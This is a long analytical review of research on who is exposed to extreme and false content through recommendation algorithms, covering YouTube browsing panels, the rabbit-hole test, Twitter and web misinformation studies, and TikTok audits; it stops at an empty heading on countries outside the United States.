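# Who is susceptible to algorithmic amplification of extreme content

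## What is the dispute about, and what would count as evidence?

Social media companies use recommendation systems, software that picks which posts and videos each person sees. Since the late 2010s, critics have argued that these systems draw ordinary people toward extreme content, meaning material that promotes hatred of a group, violence or a radical ideology. Most researchers who tracked real users found instead that a small group with hostile views does most of the watching. But some recent experiments, including one on the feed of X (formerly Twitter), report shifts in the opinions of ordinary users. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides often measure different things.

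### How a feed ranks content

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how platforms choose which posts to show a user. A quick, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. The system then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one by clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or continuing to watch. It sorts the candidates by that estimate and makes some adjustments, for example to keep one creator from filling the screen. The system records what the user does next, including scrolling past, and uses it in later estimates.

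The estimates are based on how similar users reacted to similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls this actuarial reasoning, the kind an insurer uses. YouTube explained in 2021 that if people who like the same tennis videos as you also enjoy jazz videos, it may recommend jazz videos to you, even if you have never watched one.

Platforms count different kinds of engagement. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then by expected watch time, and later added viewers' survey ratings of what they had watched. From 2018 Facebook scored each post by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by a fixed weight, adding up the results and adjusting for how close the user was to the poster. A reshare weighed 30 times as much as a like. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare (invented numbers) would score 0.10 for the like and 0.30 for the reshare, so the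 less likely reaction would make up most of the total. Facebook realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

These predictions are poor for any one person. Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. The systems do much better in the aggregate, both at identifying what will appeal to many people and at matching niche material to the few who are receptive to it. The ranking rule alone therefore does not settle the dispute, because the same mechanism could show a hateful video to a broad public or to the small audience that wants it.

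### Two claims about who is drawn in

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of the critics' claim in a *New York Times* essay of March 2018. Ingram (2018) reported in *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* that she had searched YouTube for political material during the 2016 election and found the recommended videos always more extreme, whatever the politics of the search. She compared the site to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. The customers' tastes adjust, they want more of it, and the managers reply that they only serve what people want. She wrote that the recommendation system "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", a line quoted by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube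 channels*.

The population-drift claim is that algorithms move large numbers of ordinary users toward more extreme content or views. It has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that recommendations lead people to more extreme material than they had chosen before, which is what people mean by a "rabbit hole". The second is that their tastes then shift to match that material.

The early evidence was thin. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's exercise unscientific, though a *Wall Street Journal* investigation and Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, had reached similar conclusions. In 2019 the *New York Times* told the story of Caleb Cain, a young man whom YouTube videos had transformed. The Markup, recounting this history, adds that the researcher Becca Lewis saw the algorithm as only part of how right-wing personalities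 reached new audiences. In a radio interview, WAMC's *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits* (2017), Tufekci had worried more about particular people than about the whole public, describing how people used recommendations to draw the "young, vulnerable, gullible" to their message. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes a lecture for students, still presents the broader claim about the public as an established finding.

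Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make the rival claim in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*. They reject three common beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of harmful material, that algorithms are mostly to blame for what people do see, and that social media is a main cause of wider problems such as polarization. David Rothschild, a Microsoft Research economist who co-wrote the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare". On this view, the main force is selective exposure, people's tendency to choose content that agrees with what they already think. Rothschild said in a university news report by Reissman (2024) that "algorithms reflect demand". Budak, Nyhan and colleagues do not dismiss the risk, however, and want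 researchers to measure exposure and mobilization among the extremist fringe.

But if recommendations change tastes, then demand this year is partly a product of what the system showed people last year, and the restaurant managers' defence proves nothing. Narayanan rejects the choice between blaming the algorithm and blaming the users because he thinks the two produce the effects together. To separate their contributions, researchers have to observe or alter what the system offers as well as what people choose.

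### YouTube's 2019 changes

Most of the later data were collected after YouTube had already responded to its critics. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos promoting a phony miracle cure, claiming the earth is flat, or giving false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. People could still find these videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. YouTube has outside evaluators rate videos, trains classifiers on the ratings, and demotes the videos that the classifiers mark as borderline.

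In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US views of this content from recommendations had dropped by over 50%. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% average drop in US watch time of this content from "non-subscribed" recommendations, after more than 30 changes. According to a footnote, the figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with the start of the effort in January.

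The 70% figure covers only "non-subscribed" recommendations, so someone who already subscribed to a conspiracy channel could keep receiving its videos through recommendations without affecting the figure. YouTube did not release the underlying numbers, as a *Washington Post* report in the South China Morning Post pointed out. In 2021 the company wrote that borderline content got most of its views from other platforms that link to YouTube, then changed this to "sources other than non-subscribed recommendations". Techdirt's *The Whole YouTube Radicalizes People Story Doesn't Seem To Have Much Evidence To Back It Up* (2021) recorded the change. The second wording could include recommendations to subscribers.

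YouTube's demotion of borderline videos is also separate from its rules on hate. The company began limiting recommendations of supremacist videos in 2017, which it says cut their views by 80% on average. In June 2019 it banned videos that allege one group's superiority to justify discrimination.

These changes limit what later studies can show. Data from 2020 describe the altered system, and Chen and colleagues, who collected theirs that year, acknowledge that susceptible people may have become radical before the changes. YouTube has since changed its moderation rules again. Tubefilter's *YouTube tells moderators to ease up on political, social, and cultural content* (2025) reported that moderators now leave up "public interest" videos unless more than half of the video breaks the rules, up from a quarter. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company said that creators banned under its old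 COVID-19 and election misinformation rules would get a chance to return, according to CBS News.

### Four questions

Arguments about online radicalization tend to run four questions together:

1. Who sees extreme content?
2. How much of that does the algorithm cause?
3. Whom does it change?
4. What harm follows?

Exposure means having extreme content appear on one's screen or watching it, whether or not it has any effect. Even exposure can look huge or tiny depending on how it is counted. Facebook reported in 2017 that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but Reissman notes that the same posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

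Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system causes compared with a stated alternative. There is no natural baseline for this comparison. *Lecture II* (2024), on the distribution of attention, observes that any post on a working platform reaches more people than it would on a private server, so in one sense the platform amplifies everything. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that the ranking raised both the partisanship of tweets and their hostility to the other side by 0.24 standard deviations. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) used a neutral ranking as its baseline in an experimental setting. The two papers' effect sizes are not comparable because their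 baselines differ.

Susceptibility is how much a person's beliefs or behaviour change in response to a given exposure. The heaviest viewers are not necessarily the most susceptible. A man who has held the same racist views for twenty years may watch extremist channels every night without changing any further. A lonely teenager who sees three such videos barely registers in the viewing statistics but could be changed by them. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* found a similar gap between exposure and belief for false news on Twitter. The stories reached people of diverse political views, but those who were both exposed to them and likely to believe them tended to have more extreme ideologies.

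### What each method can show

Browsing panels are the best source on who sees what. Chen and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and saved copies of the YouTube pages they viewed, including recommendations. The participants had also answered surveys, so the researchers could link viewing to attitudes. They found that a small, resentful minority did most of the watching of extreme videos. But such a panel misses whatever people watch in a phone app. It also cannot show whether a video changed anyone, since people who already agree with a video are the most likely to choose it.

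Audits test the algorithm with accounts that researchers control. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (2026) uses a typical design. It creates automated "sock puppet" accounts with fresh browser profiles, sends groups of them to different kinds of news article, and collects what YouTube recommends to each. If the groups differ only in their browsing, any difference in recommendations comes from how the algorithm responds to that browsing. An audit can therefore isolate the algorithm's contribution to what appears on the screen. It can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions, because sock puppets have none, and their scripted clicks may not match what real people do.

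A randomized experiment is the strongest design for testing whether recommendations change people. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a site that resembled YouTube and randomly gave users either balanced recommendations or ones slanted toward the video they had just watched. Participants chose up to five videos in one session, and surveys tracked their opinions over a week. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so any later difference too large to be chance comes from the recommendations. The experiment estimates an average treatment effect, the mean change across everyone, which can be near zero even if a few people change a lot. The researchers say that their design does not address long-term exposure or especially susceptible groups.

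Longitudinal surveys cover longer periods. For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation...*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months between. Those whose views had become more extreme watched videos with 13% more language of grievance than those whose views had stayed stable. This association doesn't show that the videos changed anyone's views, because a lost job or a bitter divorce could lead someone to both angry videos and more extreme views, and no survey can measure every such cause.

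Harm is the hardest of the four to study. If recommendations led one user in 10,000 to violence, a panel the size of Chen and colleagues' would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a person. Experiments can also miss damage to elections or public trust, as Narayanan explains, because it affects both the users who got the change being tested and those who did not. Comparing the two groups can then show no difference even when the damage is real.

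### Extreme, partisan and false content

Studies in this field also differ in whether they examine false, partisan or extreme content, and these categories don't always overlap. A video about a miracle cure is false but may not be hateful, a campaign advertisement is partisan but may be accurate and mild, and a recruiter for a violent movement can build a pitch from selected true stories. Yet a recent overview, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), groups work on radical YouTube channels, misinformation on Facebook and right-leaning politics on X together as algorithmic amplification.

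Results for one of these kinds of content do not transfer to the others. YouTube's 70% drop is for a mixture that includes flat-earth videos, with no separate figure for material close to hate speech. The Twitter study measured partisan and hostile tweets, which most users see routinely, so its findings do not show how often users see extremist content. Liu and colleagues showed people videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and we cannot infer from a small effect there what a month of white-nationalist videos would do. Studies also define "extreme" differently. Chandio and Nithyanand applied the word to people and measured it by their willingness to support illegal or violent action for a cause. Someone could develop that willingness without ever opening an extremist channel.

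## Who watches extreme videos, and how do they reach them?

Chen and colleagues estimate that about 6% of American adults watched a video from an extremist YouTube channel on a computer in the second half of 2020. They also found that a few very heavy viewers accounted for most of the time spent on such channels. Most of the views came from subscribers, and nearly half came by way of other websites. The accuracy of these figures depends on who joined the panel and which channels the researchers counted as extremist.

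### The panel and the channels

The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,000 people for the study. Half formed a national sample. Another 1,000 had given strongly resentful answers about race and gender in a 2018 survey, and the last 1,000 said they used YouTube several times a day or more. The researchers offered Chrome and Firefox users extra payment for installing a browser extension, and 1,181 people installed it. Data collection ran from 21 July to 31 December 2020, with a median of 133 days per person.

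The extension recorded which browser tab was active, so the researchers could estimate how long people spent on each video. It also saved copies of video pages, which showed the recommendations beside each video (usually 20) and, from the subscribe button, whether the person already followed the channel. Earlier studies of browsing histories had no record of recommendations or subscriptions.

Resentful people were much less likely to end up in the panel. The extension was installed by 39% of the national sample and 31% of the heavy YouTube users, but by only 97 of the 1,000 people chosen for their resentment. Some of those who didn't install it may have used a different browser, but the gap is large and affects the group most likely to watch the channels being studied. The researchers weighted their results to resemble the adult population, but this did not restore the political balance.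 Chen and colleagues report in the study's preprint that Trump voters made up 33% of the weighted survey sample and 19% of the weighted extension group.

People who know that someone is recording their browsing might also avoid extreme videos. The researchers could check this because the extension retrieved browsing history from the three months before people installed it. They found no discernible change in the share of time people spent on alternative or extremist channels after installing it.

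YouTube has too many videos to label individually, so the researchers labelled channels, using lists compiled by academics, journalists and monitoring groups. They classed 290 channels as "extremist", mostly channels that those sources had described as white supremacist, alt-right or hateful. They classed another 322 as "alternative", meaning channels that try to make discredited views respectable by presenting them as marginalized. This category includes men's rights activists, critics of "social justice warriors" and commentators who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 26% of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

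Both lists lean heavily towards the American far right, so the results do not cover jihadist videos, for example. By the time the study began, YouTube had removed some of the most notorious extremist channels, including former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's. Participants watched videos from only 55 of the 290 extremist channels.

### A small audience with a tiny core

Over those five months, 91% of participants visited YouTube. Chen and colleagues found that 15.4% watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% at least one from an extremist channel, compared with 43.5% for mainstream news channels. Extremist channels supplied 0.51% of all videos watched, alternative channels 2.96%, and mainstream news channels 3.57%. Alternative channels were therefore a small part of overall viewing but a substantial part of political viewing.

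Among people who watched at least one video from an extremist channel, the median time spent on these channels was 0.6 minutes a week, or about 36 seconds. The mean was 8.1 minutes because a few people watched far more than the rest. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. In a panel of this size, those shares are roughly seven and twenty people.

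The preprint calls them "superconsumers", and the two groups overlap a lot. They watch a lot of videos of all kinds. Superconsumers of extremist channels spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube and superconsumers of alternative channels spent 29 hours, while the median participant spent about 12 minutes.

The estimates are very imprecise because the core contains so few people. The 95% confidence interval is zero to 4.6% for the 0.6% figure and zero to 5.6% for the 1.7% figure. The study therefore gives good reason to think that a small minority does most of the watching, but that minority could be one adult in 200 or one in 25. News viewing was also concentrated, though less so, with 3.8% of participants accounting for 80% of it. I would not put much weight on the difference, given the width of the intervals.

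An earlier report on part of the same data found a much less concentrated audience for extremist channels. *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*, written by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues for the Anti-Defamation League, counted views in the browsing histories of 859 people from April to October 2020. It found that 9.2% had watched an extremist channel and 22.1% an alternative one, and that 6.3% of participants accounted for 80% of extremist-channel views. The later paper put that last share at 1.1%, about a sixth as large, when it counted views instead of minutes. The two analyses cover different people and months, so their results need not match exactly.

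The descriptions changed along with the numbers. The earlier report called exposure to these channels "disturbingly common". *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube*, a Dartmouth news article about the later paper, called it "quite rare". Six per cent of adults is a small share of the public but about 15 million people, so the figure can support either description.

### What the viewers already believed

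The researchers had 851 participants' answers to questions about race and gender from late 2018. Four questions measured racial resentment (for example, whether Black Americans would be as well off as white Americans if they tried harder). Two measured hostile sexism (for example, whether women who lose fairly to men usually complain of discrimination). Each scale ran from 1 to 5. People's answers changed little by 2020, with a correlation between the 2018 and 2020 scores of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism.

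Chen and colleagues then modelled weekly viewing time as a function of these attitudes, feelings toward Jews, age, sex, race and education. Hostile sexism had the clearest association with time on extremist channels, and each additional point on the scale went with about five times as much viewing. The model predicts about five seconds a week for someone at the bottom of the scale and 51 minutes for someone at the top, although the range around the 51-minute prediction runs from 7 minutes to almost six hours. Hostile sexism had no association with watching mainstream news.

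Racial resentment predicted viewing when the researchers entered it without hostile sexism, but not when they entered both. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84, so few people in the sample were high on one and low on the other. This left the model little data to separate their effects, so the result doesn't show that only sexism matters. When Chen and colleagues also controlled for political party in the preprint's supplement, hostile sexism no longer had a statistically significant association with time on extremist channels, though it still did with the number of extremist videos watched. They left party out of the main model because resentment may affect which party people support, and controlling for party would then hide part of the relationship between resentment and viewing.

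Another model in the supplement separates whether people watch at all from how much they watch. For extremist channels, hostile sexism predicted whether people watched, but among those who did, people with higher hostile sexism scores did not watch significantly more.

Most resentful people don't watch extremist channels either. In the earlier report, Chen and colleagues divided participants into thirds by racial resentment. They found that 14.7% of the most resentful third had watched an extremist channel, compared with 5.9% of the middle third and 1.3% of the least resentful third. The most resentful third accounted for 95% of all views of extremist channels, but high resentment is still a poor way to identify viewers because most people in that third had watched none.

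Nyhan interprets the association as a sign of demand. He told Picot in an interview in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that most viewers seek out these videos and do not have them "forced upon them by algorithms". The timing partly supports him, since videos watched in 2020 could not have caused attitudes measured in 2018. But the paper acknowledges that videos watched before 2018 could have.

### Subscriptions, recommendations and outside links

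Most views of extremist and alternative channels come from subscribers. People who subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 54.7% of views of extremist channels and 60.8% of views of alternative ones. Including people who subscribed to a different channel of the same type raises these figures to 84.7% and 92.9%. The equivalent figure for mainstream news is about 62%.

The 55% and 61% are shares of views, although Dartmouth presents them as the proportion of viewers who subscribe. Only 39% of people who watched an alternative channel watched one they subscribed to, and for extremist channels the figure was 52%. So roughly half of the people who watched an extremist channel were not visibly following the channels they watched, but they watched very little. Those who subscribed to no extremist channel averaged 0.04 minutes a week (two to three seconds), compared with 14.6 minutes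 for subscribers.

A subscription shows that someone wanted more of a channel, but not how they first found it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports separate experiments on YouTube-style recommendations, notes that the study's results do not rule out that the algorithm first introduced viewers to the channels.

Subscribing also affects what YouTube recommends. About 3% of the panel subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and these people received 44.7% of all recommendations to extremist channels and made 49% of the clicks on them. People who did not subscribe to any extremist channel received over half of these recommendations and made about half of the clicks. Some of them may have subscribed to alternative channels, but this breakdown does not separate them out.

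Recommendations also depend heavily on what someone is watching. Participants very rarely saw recommendations to alternative or extremist channels beside mainstream news videos or ordinary non-news videos, which together made up 96.4% of viewing. Beside extremist-channel videos, 41.1% of recommendations were for other extremist channels, and 54.3% were for either extremist or alternative channels. When people clicked on a recommendation beside an extremist-channel video, they chose an extremist or alternative channel 73.8% of the time. These channels made up just over half of the recommendations and an even larger share of the clicks, so it would be hard to attribute the result to YouTube's recommendations or viewers' preferences alone.

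The other main route to these videos is through pages outside YouTube, such as social networks, search engines and email accounts. Chen and colleagues recorded which page each person had open immediately before a video. It was an outside page for 46.6% of extremist-channel views and 52.4% of alternative-channel views. This route is only somewhat more common for these channels, since outside pages also preceded about 41% of views of every other kind of video.

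Alternative social media sites preceded 9.3% of extremist-channel views, a large share for such small platforms. The paper suggests that loose moderation on sites such as Gab and 4chan may attract extremist users. But in the preprint's list of referring sites, about two thirds of the traffic in this category came from Twitchy, a site that collects and comments on tweets from a conservative viewpoint. The sample has so few heavy viewers that one or two people's habits could produce a figure like that.

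The paper's numbers also don't support its conclusion that people rarely move from more extreme to less extreme material. Views of alternative channels preceded 3.8% of extremist-channel views, while views of extremist channels preceded 0.8% of alternative-channel views. But participants watched nearly six times as many alternative-channel videos as extremist ones, so these percentages represent about the same number of moves in each direction.

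### The four-condition test

Chen and colleagues gave the idea of a rabbit hole a precise definition, consisting of four conditions that they applied in sequence:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel than the one just watched | 0.07% | 5.4% |
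| The person did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The first condition covers every case in which a recommendation led to one of these channels. The second excludes cases in which the person was already watching something just as extreme, such as a move from one white-nationalist channel to another. It keeps moves from news or ordinary videos to an alternative channel, and from anything milder to an extremist one. The third excludes people who already followed the recommended channel, since they had already asked for its videos. The fourth excludes people who followed a similar channel and so already liked the genre.

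Of the roughly 1.1 million video views participants made, about 1,900 meet the first condition and about 110 remain after the fourth. About 20 of those, or 0.002% of all views, are on paths that end at an extremist channel.

The figures of 0.01% of visits and 3% of participants are compatible because they have different denominators. The average participant watched more than 900 videos, and one qualifying visit was enough to place someone in the 3%. About 35 people made about 110 of these visits, an average of about three each. Even under the strictest version, in which the path ends at an extremist channel, 1% of participants made at least one qualifying visit.

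Measured by share of visits, rabbit holes explain almost none of the viewing. But the share of participants is a better guide to how many people YouTube introduced to something more extreme, and that result is less reassuring than the paper's summary suggests. Of the 7.3% of participants who ever followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel, about two in five did so at least once in a way that met all four conditions.

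The supplement to the preprint describes three of the paths that ended at an extremist channel. In the first, a participant searched for the conservative commentator Dinesh D'Souza, watched a video from his channel, and followed a recommendation to PragerU, a conservative video publisher on the extremist list. In the second, a participant went from an English Heritage video to one titled "Stop The Steal.us", and followed a recommendation to a video claiming outstanding evidence of election fraud. The third path began with a *WIRED* video about the peoples of Middle-earth and led to a video on the ancient history of Ireland, from a channel on the extremist list.

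Only the second person's experience is much like the story that critics tell. The first was already looking for similar political commentary, and the third may have seen nothing hateful. When researchers label channels instead of videos, they can count harmless videos as extreme and miss an extreme video on a channel that nobody has put on a list.

Other researchers define the same phrase differently, so their counts are not comparable. Megan Brown told The Markup that her team set its threshold at the most left-leaning 5% and the most right-leaning 5% of the videos people were recommended. In a 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues use the term for recommendations that stay close to what the user is already watching. A run of woodworking videos could meet that definition but would not meet Chen and colleagues' second condition.

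The preprint also tests whether alternative and extremist videos become more common late in a session, as they should if recommendations pull people toward extremes as they keep watching. The researchers had plenty of long sessions to examine, since sessions of 11 or more videos contained 77% of all viewing and some ran to about 300 videos. They found no clear increase as sessions went on, and longer sessions did not contain a higher proportion of such videos. This is evidence against a rapid shift toward extreme videos in one sitting, but it provides little information about how someone's viewing changes over several months.

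### Why the count is a lower bound

Chen and colleagues say that readers should treat their results as a lower bound on rabbit-hole exposure in 2020. One reason is that people whom YouTube's pre-2019 system had drawn in might already have subscribed to these channels by the time the study began. The third and fourth conditions would then exclude the people on whom recommendations had worked best. Similarly, if a recommendation introduced someone to a channel during the study and they subscribed, the test would count their first visit but not the next hundred.

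The extension also missed a lot of viewing because it did not work on phones or in browsers other than Chrome and Firefox. It recorded recommendations on video pages but not on the YouTube homepage. Heavy consumers of fringe content are hard to recruit for such studies, and the low take-up among resentful people suggests that this study had the same problem. Any extremist channel missing from the lists went into the "other" category, so a recommendation to it could not count as a move to something more extreme.

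Some errors would push the count upwards, however, as with the Irish history video. The researchers could also detect a subscription only if the person watched a video from that channel during the study, so someone who had subscribed to several extremist channels but had not opened them in months would look like a newcomer to the genre. The panel almost certainly missed many rabbit-hole events, because it missed all phone viewing. It is less certain that the true rate is above 0.01% of visits or 3% of people, because nobody knows whether the missing viewing resembles what the extension recorded.

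Even a rate this low can involve many people. If 1% of the roughly 258 million adults in the United States in 2020 followed a recommendation to an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions, that would be about 2.6 million people in five months. The study's confidence interval gives a range of roughly 0.8 million to 4.6 million. Most of them probably watched a video or two and then stopped. Chen and colleagues nevertheless warn that very low rates could expose large numbers of vulnerable people over several years.

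Nyhan does not think the low count clears YouTube. He told Dartmouth that the company is still hosting these videos "for free and funneling" them to subscribers. In his interview with Picot, he said that social media probably does more harm by inflaming and mobilizing people with extreme views than by causing widespread attitude change among unwitting users. The panel supports the claim about inflaming and mobilizing people only indirectly, by showing that those with extreme views get a steady supply of videos.

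### Browsing before the 2019 changes

The best evidence for the years around Tufekci's essay comes from a much larger panel. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) analysed desktop browsing from 2016 to 2019 by more than 300,000 Americans recruited by the ratings company Nielsen. They tested whether biased recommendations, or "anti-woke" channels that present themselves as apolitical, direct people to radical political content. Their anti-woke and far-right categories correspond roughly to Chen and colleagues' alternative and extremist ones.

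Both studies found a small audience for these channels, with a few people doing most of the watching. Alternative and extremist channels took similar shares of viewing in 2019 and 2020. In the earlier panel, 36% to 41% of views of these channels came from outside YouTube, somewhat below the later study's figures. Part of the difference arises because Chen and colleagues counted arrivals from search engines such as Google, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not. Based on the preprint's list of referring sites, excluding search engines would lower the later figure for extremist channels from 47% to about 42%.

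Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had data on people's browsing outside YouTube, and those who watched far-right videos tended to visit far-right websites too. This is consistent with the idea that they were already interested in far-right content when they came to YouTube, since its algorithm doesn't control which websites people visit. The evidence is not conclusive, because someone could discover a movement on YouTube and then look for its websites.

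This makes it harder to argue that the small, committed audience of 2020 was simply a product of the 2019 changes. But the earlier panel has no record of which videos YouTube recommended or which channels people followed. Between 36% and 39% of the views of alternative and far-right channels came directly after another YouTube video, and the researchers could not see whether the viewer had clicked on a recommendation or a link posted by the video's creator. So no one can run the four-condition test on those years, when critics say the problem was at its worst.

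Both panels also recorded viewing only on computers, so their agreement is not evidence about people who watch on their phones. Even a large panel leaves a small sample when the people of interest are rare. Chandio and Nithyanand, who later collected a full year of viewing histories, started with 1,100 participants, but only 52 had both become more extreme and watched enough YouTube to analyse.

The two studies are separate evidence because different teams ran them, in different years and with different participants. The 2024 *Nature* review that rejected the critics' account is less independent of them, because its co-authors include Nyhan, who worked on one of the studies, and Rothschild, who worked on the other.

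## Does the same concentration appear on other platforms and in other countries?

Small groups of Americans account for most of the exposure to untrustworthy news on Twitter and on the web, much as they do for views of extremist channels on YouTube. However, the Twitter and web studies measured false rather than extreme content, and most of their data come from 2016 to 2020. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for TikTok, Instagram, Reddit or today's X. In India, a study of a TikTok-like app found that hateful posts reached a much broader audience than the American results would suggest.

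### Twitter in 2016

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known figure: 1% of the accounts studied received 80% of the exposure to fake news sites. The study matched voter registration records to Twitter accounts and covered 16,442 accounts that were active between 1 August and 6 December 2016. It defined fake news by its publisher, counting sites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial processes that keep reporting accurate.

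"Exposure" is a looser measure here than in the YouTube study. The researchers could not see what appeared on people's screens, so they sampled tweets from the accounts each person followed and counted every political tweet with a link as a potential exposure. The typical account in the top group had almost 4,700 of these a day, compared with 49 for the median panel member. That is more than anyone reads, and the researchers think many of the most extreme accounts were probably partly automated. They excluded this group from the rest of the analysis. The remaining 99% averaged 204 potential exposures to fake news sites in the last month of the campaign, or about 10 actual exposures if people saw 5% of the tweets from accounts they followed.

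Grinberg and colleagues also ranked people by how many political links of any kind they received. The top 1% received 12% of all political links but 74% of the links to fake news sites, so volume alone does not explain their exposure to fake news. Fake news made up 5% of all political links, so it must have made up about 31% of the political links these accounts received and about 1.5% of everyone else's.

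Exposure to Russian propaganda on Twitter was also concentrated. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian influence accounts in 2016, and that exposure was concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans.

### Web browsing from 2016 to 2024

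Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined surveys with the browsing records of 2,525 Americans from 7 October to 14 November 2016 in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (2020). They estimate that 44.3% of adults visited at least one untrustworthy site in those weeks, and that these sites supplied about 6% of the news articles people read. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites.

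Budak and colleagues list that 62% beside the Twitter figure as evidence of concentration, but the two figures measure different things. Guess and colleagues grouped people by the political slant of the sites they read, so the group includes many light readers. Their result is better evidence of the audience's politics than of how few people did most of the reading. Even within that fifth, the most conservative tenth of the public read an average of 91 articles from untrustworthy conservative sites, while the next tenth read 25.

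*The Puzzle of Misinformation* (Zhou, Yang and González-Bailón, 2023) analysed a year of browsing from 2018 by about 140,000 Americans in a Nielsen panel. About 1% of them made 65.3% of all visits to unreliable news pages, while 79% never visited one.

Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the 2016 study with 1,151 Americans between 2 October and 9 November 2020. The share who visited an untrustworthy site had fallen to 26.2%, and those who did averaged 22.8 visits, down from 32.1, even though the researchers used a list of 1,796 sites, more than three times as long as the earlier one. The paper's main text does not report the heaviest readers' share of visits. Dahlke told Stanford's news service that some people were "still consuming hundreds of misinformation websites" (*The 2020 election saw fewer people clicking on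 misinformation websites*, 2023).

The share of people exposed to untrustworthy websites fell again in 2024, to about 16%, according to *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk by Dahlke. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, based on 1,069 adults, reports that those who still visited such sites did so more often than before. That would fit an audience becoming smaller and more committed.

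But some of the decline may come from the method, because a browser log records a visit only when someone opens a page. It doesn't record a false headline that a person reads while scrolling through Facebook. Moore and colleagues found that 34.2% of people visited an untrustworthy site on a computer and 13% on a phone or tablet. They suggest that some false content may have moved to platforms such as WhatsApp and TikTok, where their software could not record it.

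### TikTok, Instagram, Reddit and X

To repeat the YouTube or Twitter measurement on these platforms, researchers would need records of what many real users saw, with a label for each post. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 include audits, samples of content and analyses of what people follow. These help show what is available on a platform, but none shows what share of users accounts for most of the exposure to extreme content.

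*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) used test accounts posing as adults and teenagers. A language model classified each video as harmful or not based on its description. Harmful content is a broader category than extreme content. Fewer than 10% of the videos were harmful when the accounts scrolled through the main feed, compared with about 28% when they searched for terms related to harm. The rates were almost the same for teenage and adult accounts.

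*Anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok* (2025) sampled posts from the same feed and found anti-establishment sentiment in less than 1% of them, although it was common in videos about conspiracy theories. The researchers infer that casual users will see little of this material and that people who look for conspiracy videos will see it regularly. This is plausible, but they counted posts and did not track what users saw.

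*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) examined far-right TikTok through invented right-wing users in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The study notes that search results cannot show how often TikTok recommends extremist posts. An invented user can show what a right-wing person might come across, but not how many such people there are.

Some researchers now ask users to donate their data. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026), 1,115 Americans donated lists of the public pages and groups they followed. The researchers collected posts from a sample of those pages from 2012 to 2023 and classed 18% of a typical user's potential exposure as political. They did not identify extreme posts separately, and in 2021 and 2022 followed sources supplied only 30% to 40% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Researchers could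 use data donation to test whether exposure to extreme content is similarly concentrated if people donated what appeared on their screens and the researchers labelled it for extremity.

### Outside the United States

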